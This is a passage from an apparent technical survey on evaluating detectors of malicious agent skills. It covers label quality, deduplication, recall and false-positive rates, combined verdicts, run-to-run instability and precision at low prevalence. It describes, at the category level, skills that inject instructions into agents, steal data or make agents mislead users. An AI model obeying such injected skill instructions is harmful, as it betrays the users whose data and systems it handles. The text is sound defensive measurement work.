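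The judge passed an instruction attack if the agent either followed it or recognised and refused it, so a pass does not always mean that the attack worked. Guo and colleagues reason that a refusal shows that the skill contains something a well-aligned agent would flag. That is a fair basis for a label, since a detector should block such a skill. But the 75.8% includes every candidate that provoked a recognisable reaction, so the share that did harm can be no higher and may be much lower.

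The check also discarded 414 instruction attacks, some of which a different agent might have obeyed. The benchmark is therefore biased towards instructions that one particular agent reacted to.

Two researchers reviewed 300 of the generated samples and agreed with every label, but they could see the automated evidence, so their check was not fully independent. Yang and colleagues later drew 150 synthetic samples from MalSkillBench and, while investigating why detectors had missed certain skills, found that two of the 150 had no malicious content. The two checks suggest that perhaps one label in a hundred is wrong, which is low enough for most comparisons between detectors.

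### How the mix of attacks changes a score

VirusTotal, the malware-analysis service, caught 21.6% of all the malicious skills in MalSkillBench but 87.9% of the wild ones. Someone who tested it only on wild samples would conclude that it was among the best detectors available. The reason is that overall recall is an average, weighted by how common each behaviour is in the sample:

overall recall = sum over behaviours of (share of samples × recall on that behaviour)

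Among the wild samples, VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the skills that deliver malware, or about 605 of 609. The published percentages imply that it caught only about 13 of the other 94, or 14%. Weighting these two rates by their shares gives the reported figure:

0.866 × 99.3% + 0.134 × 13.8% ≈ 87.9%

If malware delivery had made up a tenth of the sample, the same two rates would have given an overall recall of about 22%. Outside the wild samples, VirusTotal caught 233 of 3,241 malicious skills, or 7%.

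Even the 87.9% figure probably overstates VirusTotal's performance. The wild collection grew out of published security reports, so antivirus companies had already had time to learn to recognise the malware. VirusTotal might have caught fewer of these skills on the day they appeared.

Neither figure predicts how well a detector would perform on a real hub. The lower one comes from a grid whose cells have roughly equal weight, but real attacks are not spread that evenly. The higher one reflects only a few campaigns. Reporting wild and synthetic results separately, with recall for each type of attack, is more useful because readers can then weight the results by the mix of attacks they expect.

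### Having enough samples of each attack type

A breakdown by attack type is useful only if each type has enough samples. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) show both the value and the limits of a breakdown in *SkillsMetric*, where they tested a static analyser, a program that examines files without running them, on 2,000 benign skills and 266 malicious ones of 16 types. They made 199 of the malicious samples by inserting attacks into real skills and wrote the rest separately. The totals below are calculated from their rates for each type.

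| Layer | Attack types | Samples | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Plain commands, data theft, remote scripts, binary programs, and four kinds of disguised code | 209 | 143 (68%) |
| System | Destroying files, persistent access, altering the environment, abusing resources | 37 | 13 (35%) |
| Semantic | Prompt injection, social engineering, split modules, supply-chain attacks | 20 | 10 (50%) |

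The analyser caught 26 of 28 data-theft attacks but none of the 11 that destroyed files. Chen and colleagues explain that static analysis can detect attacks that leave structural traces, such as data flowing from a stored password to the network, unusual combinations of software libraries, or text with abnormal statistics. It can't detect ordinary code used for a harmful purpose, such as a command that deletes a user's projects, which has the same form as one that clears temporary files. Natural-language instructions leave no trace in code. The analyser caught 5 of 12 prompt injections, all of which also contained blocks of code.

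The explanation is more convincing than the individual percentages. A detector that catches one attack in five would still miss 11 in a row about 9% of the time, so zero out of 11 is weak evidence by itself. It is persuasive here because none of the analyser's five stages had anything to react to. The prompt injection result is compatible with a true detection rate from about 15% to 72%, and the 100% rate for supply-chain attacks comes from two samples. MalSkillBench has about 30 generated samples per cell, which is better but still leaves a margin of error of up to 18 percentage points either way.

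### Removing duplicates

Large campaigns fill a collection with copies of the same skill, so Yang and colleagues fingerprinted each skill by its file paths and contents and kept one per fingerprint. This cut MalSkillBench's wild samples from 703 to 193 and SkillTrustBench's from 37 to 2, which was too few to use. All 157 skills in Liu and colleagues' collection remained.

*MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a separate benchmark from MalSkillBench despite the similar name, drew on 13 public collections. Its 8,414 malicious records contained 7,539 distinct texts. Removing exact duplicates removed 514 of the 3,944 records from MalSkillBench, leaving 3,430. That is close to the 510 that Yang and colleagues removed from the wild part alone, which suggests that the generated samples include few exact copies.

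Copies distort a score because a detector that recognises one template gets credit for every copy of it. When someone tunes a detector on part of a collection and tests it on the rest, copies of the same skill may also appear in both parts. Removing exact copies does not solve this, because attackers reuse templates with small changes. Wang and colleagues therefore grouped the distinct texts into 4,588 families by similarity of structure.

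They then trained a simple classifier on word frequencies and measured its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the malicious and benign classes. It scored 0.932 when they split the skills at random and 0.916 when they kept each malicious family on one side of the split. The score fell to 0.665 when they tested it on collections left out of training. The classifier still caught 95.6% of the malicious skills, but it also flagged 62.4% of the benign ones. It had apparently learned the wording of particular collections and treated unfamiliar wording as a sign of malice. A test set should therefore include at least one source that was not used to build or tune the detector.

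A hub should keep copies in the test set when it wants to measure what share of malicious uploads it would have stopped, because each upload is a separate chance for a user to install the attack. It should still report how many campaigns those uploads represent.

### Separating intent from harm

After removing duplicates, Yang and colleagues checked the labels of the wild skills. They asked whether each skill was designed to compromise its user and, separately, whether its behaviour could cause damage. They labelled a skill malicious if it was designed to compromise the user, even if it would fail. A skill with a legitimate purpose counted as risky if it could still cause damage and benign otherwise. A skill whose purpose was unclear counted as suspicious.

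| Collection | Labelled malicious | Confirmed malicious | Found benign | Risky or suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 157 | 95 | 34 | 28 |
| MalSkillBench, wild samples without duplicates | 193 | 148 | 19 | 26 |

39% of the first collection and 23% of the second lost their malicious label. Security researchers had already examined all these skills by hand, and Liu and colleagues had also watched theirs run in a sandbox. Hub maintainers removed all 157 skills after hearing of them. Liu and colleagues regard this as validation, but it is weak because a maintainer has little reason to keep a skill that researchers have reported as malicious.

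Different definitions don't fully explain the disagreement, since Liu and colleagues also required signs of intentional abuse. But the behaviours they looked for included running code from outside sources and having functions that the skill's description doesn't mention. Honest but careless authors also write skills with these behaviours, so two careful reviewers can judge the same skill differently. The newer labels are better for testing because they separate carelessness from malice, but they also depend on judgement.

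Yang and colleagues left the risky and suspicious skills out of their tests. That makes the results easier to interpret, but the test is then easier than real use, where a hub has to handle such skills. A tester can keep these skills as a separate group and report how many the detector blocks, without calling those verdicts right or wrong.

Careful review takes a manageable amount of time. In *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026), three experts reviewed 7,787 versions of JavaScript packages that earlier datasets had listed as malicious, and rejected 1,367 of them (18%). The work took about 287 expert-hours, or a little over two minutes per version. It was this fast because software first located the sensitive operations, and the experts judged intent only at those places. Malicious instructions may involve no such operation, so reviewers of skills will probably have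 to read the whole text, which will take longer.

### Circular labels

Some collections count a skill as malicious because an existing scanner flagged it. These labels are circular, since the same scanner will get perfect recall on them however many attacks it missed. They also inflate the scores of similar scanners, and they penalise a different kind of detector for catching attacks that the first scanner missed.

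A scanner's measured recall can depend heavily on the choice of labels. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera et al., 2026) gives the results of VirusTotal, static rules and SkillSpector for 67,453 skills, along with the verdicts of ClawScan, the hub's own review. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of the skills, but in 81.9% of those cases only one did. If ClawScan's 206 malicious verdicts were treated as the truth, VirusTotal would have a recall of 72.8% and SkillSpector 6.8%. If its 25,504 suspicious verdicts were used instead, VirusTotal's recall would be 12.7% and SkillSpector's 75.3%.

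Because ClawScan draws on the scanners' results, its verdict is not independent of them. Koc and colleagues warn that SkillSpector and ClawScan may agree only because both rely on a language model, and they ask others not to treat the labels as ground truth. Wang and colleagues did not trust any label backed only by a scanner, so they did not use 169,676 of the 182,699 records they had gathered as evidence of what is malicious or benign.

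The same problem affects older malware research. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) examined a dataset labeled by automatically grouping similar files. Repeating the grouping recovered 77% of the labels, so a classifier's accuracy on that dataset largely measures how well it reproduces the grouping.

Having people review the flagged skills removes many false alarms. Two reviewers confirmed only 400 of the 620 skills flagged by the detector in *MalSkills* (2026), so without review more than a third of the labels would have been doubtful. Security tools are a predictable source of false alarms. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) reports a sandbox test of 25 skills that a scanner had flagged with high confidence. The test confirmed 18 as malicious and left four undecided. The other three were false alarms, all of them security testing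 tools. Chen and colleagues likewise found that the highest-scoring of 138,133 real skills were mostly legitimate security tools.

Reviewers cannot add back attacks that the scanners missed. Liu and colleagues began with 98,380 skills but ran only the 4,287 that matched suspicious patterns. Of these, 762 did something notable in the sandbox, and the two reviewers confirmed 157 as malicious. The collection therefore omits any malicious skills among the other 94,093, which gives an advantage to detectors that look for similar patterns. SkillSpector may have this advantage, because its method builds on *Agent Skills in the Wild*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers. In Yang and colleagues' tests, its static rules caught 95.8% of Liu and colleagues' confirmed malicious skills but only 41.2% of those from MalSkillBench's wild samples. Differences between the attack campaigns in the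 two collections could also explain the gap.

### Finding benign packages

Benign labels can be circular too. For the benign skills in MalSkillBench, Guo and colleagues used the 4,000 most-downloaded skills on ClawHub that had passed the hub's screening. Popular skills are a sensible choice, because blocking one by mistake affects many users and attackers like to imitate them. But VirusTotal is part of that screening, so any skill the hub blocked because of VirusTotal could not enter the benign set. VirusTotal flagged only four of the 4,000 skills, and this 0.1% is therefore not an independent measure of its false alarms. In Koc and colleagues' data, it flagged 4.4% of the skills that ClawScan classified as clean, though the two studies may have counted flags differently, and popular skills may be cleaner than most.

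Wang and colleagues left these 4,000 skills out of their main benign set for lack of strong evidence. They kept 2,235 of the 48,217 candidates across all their sources. They also excluded all 34 texts they found labelled both malicious and benign, whether in different collections or in different parts of the same one.

A good benign set also makes it hard for a detector to pass the test by recognising where a skill came from. MalSkillBench's generated attacks use skills from SkillsMP as their disguise, while its benign skills come from ClawHub, so a trained detector could learn to tell the two hubs apart. The test that Yang and colleagues built from Skill-Inject avoids this by using 20 unmodified real skills and 100 malicious versions of them, so the inserted attack is the main difference. Twenty benign skills are too few to measure the false-positive rate precisely, but the approach would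 work on a larger scale.

### A checklist for a test set

- Define "malicious" in writing before labelling anything, and decide what to do with skills that are careless or unclear.
- Have at least two people judge each wild sample without seeing any detector's verdict. Publish how often they agreed and how they settled disputes.
- Run each generated sample with an agent, and record whether the agent carried out the attack, refused it or ignored it.
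- Remove exact copies, group near-copies into families, and state how many accounts or campaigns the wild samples come from.
- Report wild and synthetic results separately, with recall and the number of samples for each attack type. About 100 samples per type keep the margin of error within ten percentage points.
- Reject labels that rest only on a scanner. Check also whether a scanner chose which packages people reviewed.
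- Include difficult benign packages, such as security tools and skills that legitimately handle passwords or upload files.
- Include the unmodified originals of the skills used to make synthetic attacks.
- Keep at least one whole source out of the development and tuning of the detector.
- Save a dated copy of every file. Hubs delete malicious skills, and public datasets may not match their descriptions: Wang and colleagues found three example skills in the public release of a collection described as having more than 3,000.

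## Measuring accuracy on packages that do not adapt

Two large comparisons from 2026 tested detectors on fixed collections of skills, which no attacker had revised to evade the detectors. In June, Guo and colleagues ran twelve detector configurations on MalSkillBench. In November, Yang and colleagues tested six detectors on seven datasets, using three backend models. In both studies, the strongest detectors caught more than 85% of the malicious skills. These detectors differed much more in how many benign skills they blocked.

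### Twelve configurations on one benchmark

Guo and colleagues tested every detector on the same 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills. They ran Cisco's scanner and one from the software-monitoring company Sentry both with rules alone and with a language model added. Cisco's scanner and AI-Infra-Guard used GPT-5.4-mini, and Sentry's used Claude Haiku 4.5. The false-positive rates below are the published false-alarm counts divided by 4,000.

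| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | 98.4% | 23.4% | 0.886 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% | 0.856 |
| Cisco skill-scanner with a model | 92.7% | 36.6% | 0.807 |
| skillscan-security | 84.0% | 63.6% | 0.676 |
| LLM Guard | 44.6% | 30.4% | 0.509 |
| Cisco skill-scanner, rules only | 35.6% | 9.6% | 0.490 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% | 0.438 |
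| Sentry, rules only | 28.7% | 13.7% | 0.402 |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 0.355 |
| Panguard Skill Auditor | 18.6% | 5.7% | 0.299 |
| SkillScan | 14.5% | 6.1% | 0.240 |
| Skill Security Scan | 8.7% | 21.5% | 0.133 |

Sentry's full mode missed only 64 malicious skills, but it blocked 937 benign ones. The benign skills came from ClawHub's most-downloaded list, so a hub that enforced these verdicts automatically would lose nearly a quarter of its popular catalogue. Nobody reviewed the 4,000 skills by hand, so a few of the alarms may be justified, but 937 is too many unless a great many of the labels are wrong.

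A detector with high overall recall can still miss many attacks written purely as instructions. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of code attacks and 99.1% of attacks split between code and instructions, but only 74.8% of instruction attacks. Cisco's scanner with a model caught 96.5% of code attacks and 83.1% of instruction attacks. Both did worst on skills that make the agent give its user biased or false information, catching 35.8% and 32.1% of them. Sentry's full mode caught 97.6% of instruction attacks. The detailed results show a collapse on instruction attacks only in detectors other than the strongest, although the paper's abstract gives the impression that the strongest one collapses.

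GPT-5.4-mini also judged which instruction attacks worked well enough to enter the benchmark. This might have favoured the two detectors that call the same model, but they did worse on those attacks than Sentry's detector. Yang and colleagues did not test Sentry, so its lead has been shown on only one benchmark, with one backend model.

F1 is a poor way to rank this table, because about half the skills are malicious and blocking everything therefore scores well. If p is the malicious share, that score is:

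F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

With p at 0.496, blocking everything scores 0.66. Eight of the twelve configurations score lower, including VirusTotal, which is plainly more useful than blocking everything because it almost never raises a false alarm. In Yang and colleagues' test, p is 0.60 and blocking everything scores 0.75, so the 0.771 they report for skillscan-security is only slightly better.

### Six detectors on seven datasets

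Yang and colleagues used 886 malicious and 591 benign skills, after the relabelling and deduplication described earlier. They ran each model-based detector once with each of three backends. Each cell gives recall, then the false-positive rate.

| Detector | Qwen3.6 | DeepSeek-V4 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| skill-vetter | 93.0% / 6.3% | 92.4% / 7.1% | 94.6% / 30.8% |
| skill-scanner | 95.1% / 17.8% | 94.1% / 17.6% | 88.1% / 16.6% |
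| SkillSpector | 68.7% / 7.0% | 85.8% / 10.3% | 94.2% / 22.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 87.5% / 13.6% | 79.8% / 7.3% | 86.1% / 8.5% |

skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 did best overall, missing 62 malicious skills and blocking 37 benign ones. With DeepSeek-V4 it missed five more and blocked five more, which is too small a difference to rank the two models. Even with several hundred benign skills, the 6.3% carries a margin of error: the 95% interval runs from about 4.6% to 8.5%.

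The 93% recall does not hold for every kind of attack. Yang and colleagues later ran skill-vetter on SkillSafetyBench, a collection of researcher-made attacks not included in the main comparison. With Qwen3.6 it missed an average of 109 of the 154 malicious skills, and with GPT-5.4 it missed 52. GPT-5.4 had given skill-vetter its worst results in the main comparison but gave the best results of the three models here.

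The datasets also differ in how much a language model improves detection. In OASB, where most attacks are written in ordinary prose, the rules of skill-scanner and SkillSpector caught 7.5% and 11.8% of the malicious skills. Adding Qwen3.6 raised those rates to 96.8% and 64.5%.

Yang and colleagues excluded scans that ended in an error from their scoring, and skillscan-security failed on 53 skills, all of them malicious. A hub that lets a package through when a scan fails, for example by exceeding a time limit, would have passed those 53. Counting them as misses, the detector's recall would drop from 85.1% to 80.0%.

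### One scanner, three false-positive rates

Cisco's scanner appears in both comparisons and in a third, smaller one. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills. The three teams got very different results when they ran the scanner with a model switched on.

| Study | Backend model | Benign skills | Recall | False-positive rate |
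|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3.6, DeepSeek-V4, GPT-5.4 | 591 from seven datasets | 88.1–95.1% | 16.6–17.8% |
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini | 4,000 popular skills from ClawHub | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Qwen3:8B | 60 from MalSkillBench and a curated list | 85.0% | 66.7% |

Chance does not explain the gap, because even with a sample as small as 60 skills, the 95% interval around 66.7% runs only from about 54% to 77%.

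The most obvious explanation is that the studies used different benign skills, which we can check for the first two. Yang and colleagues drew 150 of their benign skills at random from Guo and colleagues' 4,000. Their published recall and F1 on that dataset imply that the scanner blocked between 18 and 26 of the 150 (12% to 17%), depending on the model, which is still far below 37%. With the model off, the same calculation gives 16 of 150, or 11%, close to the 9.6% that Guo and colleagues found. The scanner's rules therefore performed similarly in both studies, and the results diverged only when a model was added. The most likely causes are the backend model and changes to the scanner's model stage between releases. Yang and colleagues used version 2.0.11, while Guo and colleagues used the latest release when they froze their benchmark, which was probably an earlier one.

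The 67% false alarm rate is harder to explain. Truong-Le and colleagues used the scanner's own safe-or-unsafe verdict, which by Cisco's definition follows the same block rule that Yang and colleagues applied, so the rule can't account for the difference between those two studies. Qwen3:8B, a small model, clearly added false alarms. Without it, only 33 of the 60 benign skills triggered any alert, however minor, so at least 7 of the 40 blocks came from the model's findings. But most of the benign skills in the collection came from a list that the team did not check for security, and the sample may contain more skills that look or are dangerous. The study can't show how much the model and the sample each contributed to the rate.

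When the scanner runs without a model, its results depend heavily on the block rule. Truong-Le and colleagues counted any alert as a block, a threshold chosen on separate development data, and got 91% recall with a 55% false-positive rate. Yang and colleagues required a high or critical finding and got 36% recall with a 12% false-positive rate. Wang and colleagues also required a high or critical finding, but gave the scanner only the instruction text of skills from three held-out sources. It caught 2.5% of the malicious skills and blocked 1.1% of the benign ones. SkillSpector's rules, which caught 52% of the malicious skills in Yang and colleagues' test, caught none in this one. Much of that drop may come from withholding the scripts, where rules find most of their evidence.

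Users can shift the results further without changing the model. Cisco supplies three preset policies (strict, balanced and permissive) that determine which rules fire and how severe their findings are rated.

With a model enabled, this scanner blocked at least about one in six benign skills in all three studies, and a poorly chosen model can make this rate much worse. The three rates don't predict what another organisation will see. They also don't show that the scanner improved between June and November, because too much else changed.

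Truong-Le and colleagues also tested their own detector, which adds evidence from running each skill in a sandbox. It caught 68 of the 80 malicious skills, as many as Cisco's scanner with a model, and blocked 5 of the 60 benign ones, while Cisco's blocked 40. Their detector used a model with 122 billion parameters for its final decisions and Cisco's used one with 8 billion, so the comparison is weak evidence of which design is better.

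### Detectors borrowed from other fields

An organisation that already has a tool for catching prompt injection or malicious software packages may hope to reuse it. Guo and colleagues tried six prompt-injection tools and five malicious-package tools. For the prompt-injection tools, they joined SKILL.md and any scripts into one text.

| Tool | Built for | Recall | Benign skills blocked, of 4,000 |
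|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | Prompt injection | 100.0% | 4,000 |
| DataSentinel | Prompt injection | 99.7% | 3,979 |
| NeMo Guardrails | Prompt injection | 96.0% | 3,478 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Prompt injection | 26.2% | 1,255 |
| MELON | Prompt injection | 14.4% | 59 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Prompt injection | 12.9% | 6 |
| SAP-DT | Software packages | 99.5% | 3,858 |
| OSSGadget | Software packages | 97.3% | 3,587 |
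| Bandit4Mal | Software packages | 36.2% | 242 |
| GuardDog | Software packages | 15.4% | 49 |
| MalGuard-MLP | Software packages | 15.1% | 4 |

DataSentinel blocks nearly everything, so its recall does not show that it can tell malicious skills from benign ones. Like other detectors that look for instructions in data, it finds them in almost any skill. Llama Guard 3 blocks too little, because it is a classifier for openly harmful text, and a request to install a helper program or upload a file does not look harmful without checking whether the task needs it. Prompt Guard 2 blocked 31% of benign skills and 26% of malicious ones, so a skill it blocked was slightly less likely to be malicious than one picked at random.

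The package scanners look for dangerous functions, suspicious dependencies and similar signs in code. Some flag the ordinary scripts in many benign skills, while the stricter ones miss attacks written in prose. Guo and colleagues argue that tuning cannot fix this, since each family of tools examines only half of a skill. Their results are consistent with this, but they ran the tools as published and did not retrain any of them on skills. A retrained classifier might do better on skills like those it was trained on. Wang and colleagues' simple text classifiers did, but they blocked more than 60% of benign skills from unfamiliar sources.

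General malware patterns did no better in Truong-Le and colleagues' test. Rules written for YARA, a pattern-matching tool, caught 91% of the malicious skills but also blocked 82% of the benign ones. Benign skills triggered 106 alerts on average and malicious ones 60, so a high alert count does not indicate malice.

### Joining the verdicts of several detectors

If one tool reads code and another reads instructions, it seems natural to run both. There are two simple ways to join their verdicts. Under OR, a package is blocked if either detector objects, and under AND only if both do. Suppose the detectors have recalls r₁ and r₂ and false-positive rates f₁ and f₂, and that they err independently. Then:

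OR: recall = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂), false-positive rate = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)

AND: recall = r₁ × r₂, false-positive rate = f₁ × f₂

Combining detectors' verdicts with OR can only raise the true-positive and false-positive rates, while combining them with AND can only lower both. Combining helps when it improves one rate a lot and barely worsens the other, which requires detectors that are already fairly accurate.

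The borrowed tools performed poorly even when Guo and colleagues combined them in pairs. Blocking a skill when either SAP-DT or DataSentinel flagged it caught every malicious skill but also blocked every benign one. Requiring both MalGuard-MLP and one of the cautious prompt-injection tools to flag a skill removed almost all false alarms, but recall was 5% or less. Among the pairs that required both tools to agree, those with recall above 94% still blocked at least 80% of benign skills.

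Guo and colleagues then added one borrowed tool from each family to a good detector, either Sentry's full mode or AI-Infra-Guard. They reported the pair that scored best, but even with the pairs picked in hindsight, the borrowed tools contributed nothing useful. With Sentry, the best combination that flagged a package if any tool did lowered F1 from 0.886 to 0.885. Requiring at least one borrowed tool to confirm AI-Infra-Guard's alarms raised its F1 from 0.856 to 0.859. Requiring all three tools to agree cut the false-positive rate to between 1.2% and 1.6%, but recall fell to about 36%.

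No rule for joining yes-or-no answers can recover what neither tool examines, which is how well the code and instructions fit the advertised task.

Skill-vetter and skill-scanner with Qwen3.6, which do examine it, might combine better. If their errors were independent, flagging a skill only when both detectors flag it would give 88% recall with a false-positive rate of 1.1%. For a team that cares most about false alarms, that would beat any single detector in either study. But neither study tested this pair, and independence is doubtful because both detectors would use the same model to judge the same text. Before combining them, it would help to count how often both err on the same skill.

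Koc and colleagues found that the three scanners on ClawHub, a live hub, rarely flagged the same skills. For any two scanners, the skills that both flagged made up at most 10.4% of those that either flagged, only slightly more than chance would produce. Blocking every skill that at least one scanner flagged would have removed 53% of the 67,453 skills, while blocking only those that all three flagged would have removed 468, or 0.7%. A later analysis, *After the Party* (2026), also found that three ClawHub scanners disagreed on 23,702 of 61,990 listings.

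Agreement between scanners is weak evidence too. *Skill or Threat?* (2026) points out that several scanners that rate a skill as low risk may be looking for the same things and missing the same attacks. A second detector is useful for the attacks it catches that the first one missed, which a tester can measure only on skills with trustworthy labels.

### How much depends on the backend model

Changing the backend model mostly reduces missed attacks while increasing false alarms, or the reverse. SkillSpector's recall rose from 68.7% with Qwen3.6 to 94.2% with GPT-5.4, but its false-positive rate tripled. The same change was not worthwhile for skill-vetter, which caught only 1.6 percentage points more of the malicious skills and blocked almost five times the share of benign ones.

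Some combinations of detector and model have very low recall on one dataset but normal recall overall. AI-Infra-Guard caught 72.6% of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues had collected in the wild when it used Qwen3.6, but only 9.5% when it used DeepSeek-V4. With DeepSeek-V4 it still caught at least 79% on each of the other six datasets, so its overall recall was 79.8%. skill-scanner caught 92% or 93% of Liu and colleagues' malicious skills with the two cheaper models but only 39% with GPT-5.4.

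Yang and colleagues explain that malicious and benign skills in this collection look alike because the benign ones are those that lost their malicious label in the team's review. This similarity explains false alarms better than missed attacks. The dominance of a single source may also matter. Guo and colleagues report that its skills shared nearly the same template, so a model that misjudges the template misses dozens of skills at once.

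### How much changes from one run to the next

A language model can give different answers to the same input because it normally picks each word partly at random. Its answers can still vary with that randomness turned off, because small numerical differences remain. Yang and colleagues cite Cisco's own measurements, in which the verdict changed for 14% of skills across five runs with the randomness off.

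Yang and colleagues ran each detector three times with Qwen3.6 and counted the skills whose verdict was not the same every time.

| Detector | Most stable dataset | Least stable dataset |
|---|---|---|
| skill-scanner | 1.2% | 16.3% |
| skill-vetter | 2.5% | 33.3% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 11.2% | 64.3% |
| SkillSpector | 11.7% | 57.4% |

Liu and colleagues' wild skills were the least stable for all four. There, AI-Infra-Guard changed its verdict on 83 of 129 skills. To see how bad that is, suppose a detector blocks a given skill with probability p on each run. The chance that three runs disagree is:

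1 − p³ − (1 − p)³ = 3p(1 − p)

This reaches its maximum of 75% when p is one half, which is what a detector would score by tossing a coin for every skill. AI-Infra-Guard scored close to that, but it ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off to save time, which may have made it less stable than in normal use. The team did not repeat the test with the other two models.

Average scores do not show how often verdicts change between runs. On MalSkillBench's wild skills, SkillSpector's verdict changed for 42.2% of skills, yet the standard deviation of its F1 over the three runs was only 0.016. Some skills moved from blocked to passed while a similar number moved the other way, and the total hardly changed. This may not matter to a researcher comparing detectors, but it should matter to a user who sees one clean result, because another scan might have blocked the same skill.

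Taking the majority verdict of three runs makes the results steadier but not always more accurate. If a single run has a 70% chance of blocking a malicious skill, the majority verdict raises that chance to 78%, but if a single run has only a 30% chance, the majority verdict lowers it to 22%.

### What a tester should run and report

Three runs are enough to show that a detector is unstable, but they give a poor estimate of how much its scores vary. If scores vary roughly normally, the true standard deviation could be from about half to six times the estimate from three runs. With five runs, the range narrows to between 0.6 and 2.9 times. Five runs of the whole test set are a sensible minimum for choosing between detectors with similar scores, and they cost little with an inexpensive model. The tester should report the share of skills whose verdict changed, along with the mean and spread of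 recall and the false-positive rate.

An evaluation should report those two rates together, with the counts behind them, for each source of skills. It should also include the breakdown of recall by attack type from the earlier checklist. Each backend model that users might choose needs its own row. To repeat or interpret the test, readers need to know the detector's version, the policy, the block rule and how failed scans were treated.

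A few hundred skills can be enough to estimate a detector's accuracy. Yang and colleagues sampled 150 malicious and 150 benign skills from each of two large collections, then compared detectors' scores on the samples with their scores on the full collections. The scores, a version of F1 that gives the two classes equal weight, differed by less than 0.03 in twelve of sixteen comparisons. Three of the four larger differences involved SkillSpector, which scored 0.831 on one sample and 0.771 on the full collection.

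Margins of error should allow for skills that resemble each other. The evaluation in *LatentTriad* (2026), which proposes another detector, is a good model. Its 5,830 skills form 1,954 groups linked by shared text, attack family or pairing, and no group is split between training and testing. The researchers calculated the margins by redrawing whole groups at random 2,000 times and recalculating the scores each time. Treating every skill as independent would have made the results look more certain than they are. The paper also reports two averages, one weighting every skill equally and one weighting every source equally, so a large source cannot hide a failure on a small one.

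## Reading an alarm when malicious packages are rare

Someone looking at an alarm needs to know how likely the flagged package is to be malicious, which is the detector's precision. On a hub where malicious packages are rare, even an accurate detector can have very low precision.

### From error rates to precision

Suppose that a hub holds N packages and that a share p of them, the prevalence, is malicious. A detector with recall r and false-positive rate f raises N × p × r correct alarms and N × (1 − p) × f false ones. N cancels out, which leaves:

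precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

In the hub study by Yang and colleagues, skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 had 93.0% recall and a 6.3% false-positive rate. If 160 of 100,000 packages were malicious, it would catch about 149 of them at those rates and wrongly block about 6,290 of the 99,840 benign ones, so only 2.3% of its alarms would be correct. With GPT-5.4, which raised the false-positive rate to 30.8%, only 0.5% of alarms would be correct.

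VirusTotal had 21.6% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate in the benchmark by Guo and colleagues. On the same hub, it would catch about 35 malicious packages and wrongly flag about 100 benign ones, so 26% of the packages it flagged would be malicious.

The same calculation is easier in odds. Before any scan, the odds that a package is malicious are 160 to 99,840, or 1 to 624. An alarm multiplies these odds by r / f, the recall divided by the false-positive rate. That factor is about 15 for skill-vetter, which gives odds of 1 to 42, and 216 for VirusTotal, which gives about 1 to 3. Halving skill-vetter's false-positive rate would double the odds, while perfect recall would raise them by only 8%. For half of its alarms to be right, skill-vetter could block at most about one benign package in 670.

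How much a clean result lowers the risk also depends on the scanner. About 1 in 8,400 packages that skill-vetter passes is malicious. For VirusTotal, the rate is 1 in 800, hardly better than the 1 in 625 before the scan.

### Which errors cost more

On this hub, skill-vetter catches 114 more malicious packages than VirusTotal and raises 6,190 more false alarms. It is the better choice if a missed malicious package does more than 54 times as much harm as a false alarm.

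How much harm a false alarm does depends on what happens next. A developer who checks ten packages with skill-vetter can expect fewer than one false alarm, and can respond by reading the package or choosing another. A missed attack could expose all the developer's passwords, so high recall is worth that effort. A hub that automatically blocked every flagged package would shut out 6,290 benign ones. If people reviewed the flagged packages instead, at ten minutes each, they would need about 1,070 hours to find the 149 malicious ones. Reviewing VirusTotal's alarms would take 22 hours, but 125 malicious packages would stay on the hub. A hub should therefore use a sensitive detector to choose which packages to examine further, and not let it block packages on its own.

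### How rare malicious packages are

The 0.16% prevalence in these examples comes from Liu and colleagues, who confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380 on two hubs in January 2026. They regard this as a lower bound. They ran only the skills that matched their patterns, for 60 seconds each time, so they could have missed an attack that stayed dormant for longer.

To estimate how many attacks they had missed, they reviewed 413 of the 4,130 candidates that they had run but not confirmed. They judged 1.9% to be real attacks, which suggests about 78 missed attacks among the 4,130. Another 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired. Nobody saw these skills do harm, and a conditional trigger is weak evidence of malice, so they should not count as confirmed attacks, although the paper's appendix calls them dormant malware.

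The lower bound also depends on the labels, because Yang and colleagues accepted only 95 of the 157 as malicious. The next table shows how the two detectors' precision changes with the assumed prevalence if their error rates stay the same.

| Malicious packages counted | Prevalence | skill-vetter's precision | VirusTotal's precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 95 that Yang and colleagues accepted | 0.10% | 1.4% | 17% |
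| The 157 that Liu and colleagues confirmed | 0.16% | 2.3% | 26% |
| Those 157 and the estimated 78 missed attacks | 0.24% | 3.4% | 34% |
| All of these and every dormant candidate | 4.2% | 39% | 90% |
| Koi's first audit of ClawHub, February 2026 | 11.9% | 67% | 97% |

The last row describes a hub in the middle of the ClawHavoc campaign. An alarm from the same detector can be almost certainly false in a quiet month but probably right during an attack. A single campaign can double the prevalence of malicious packages, as one publisher did in the survey by Liu and colleagues. A hub should keep estimating its own prevalence from the alarms its reviewers confirm.

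Liu and colleagues also calculate that Cisco's scanner, using rules alone, had a precision of at most 1.1% on their collection of real skills, even if it caught every malicious one. The 99.6% precision of their own method comes from a test set in which half the skills were malicious, so the two figures are not comparable and do not support the 90-fold improvement that Liu and colleagues claim.

### Why a false-positive rate may not hold for a whole hub

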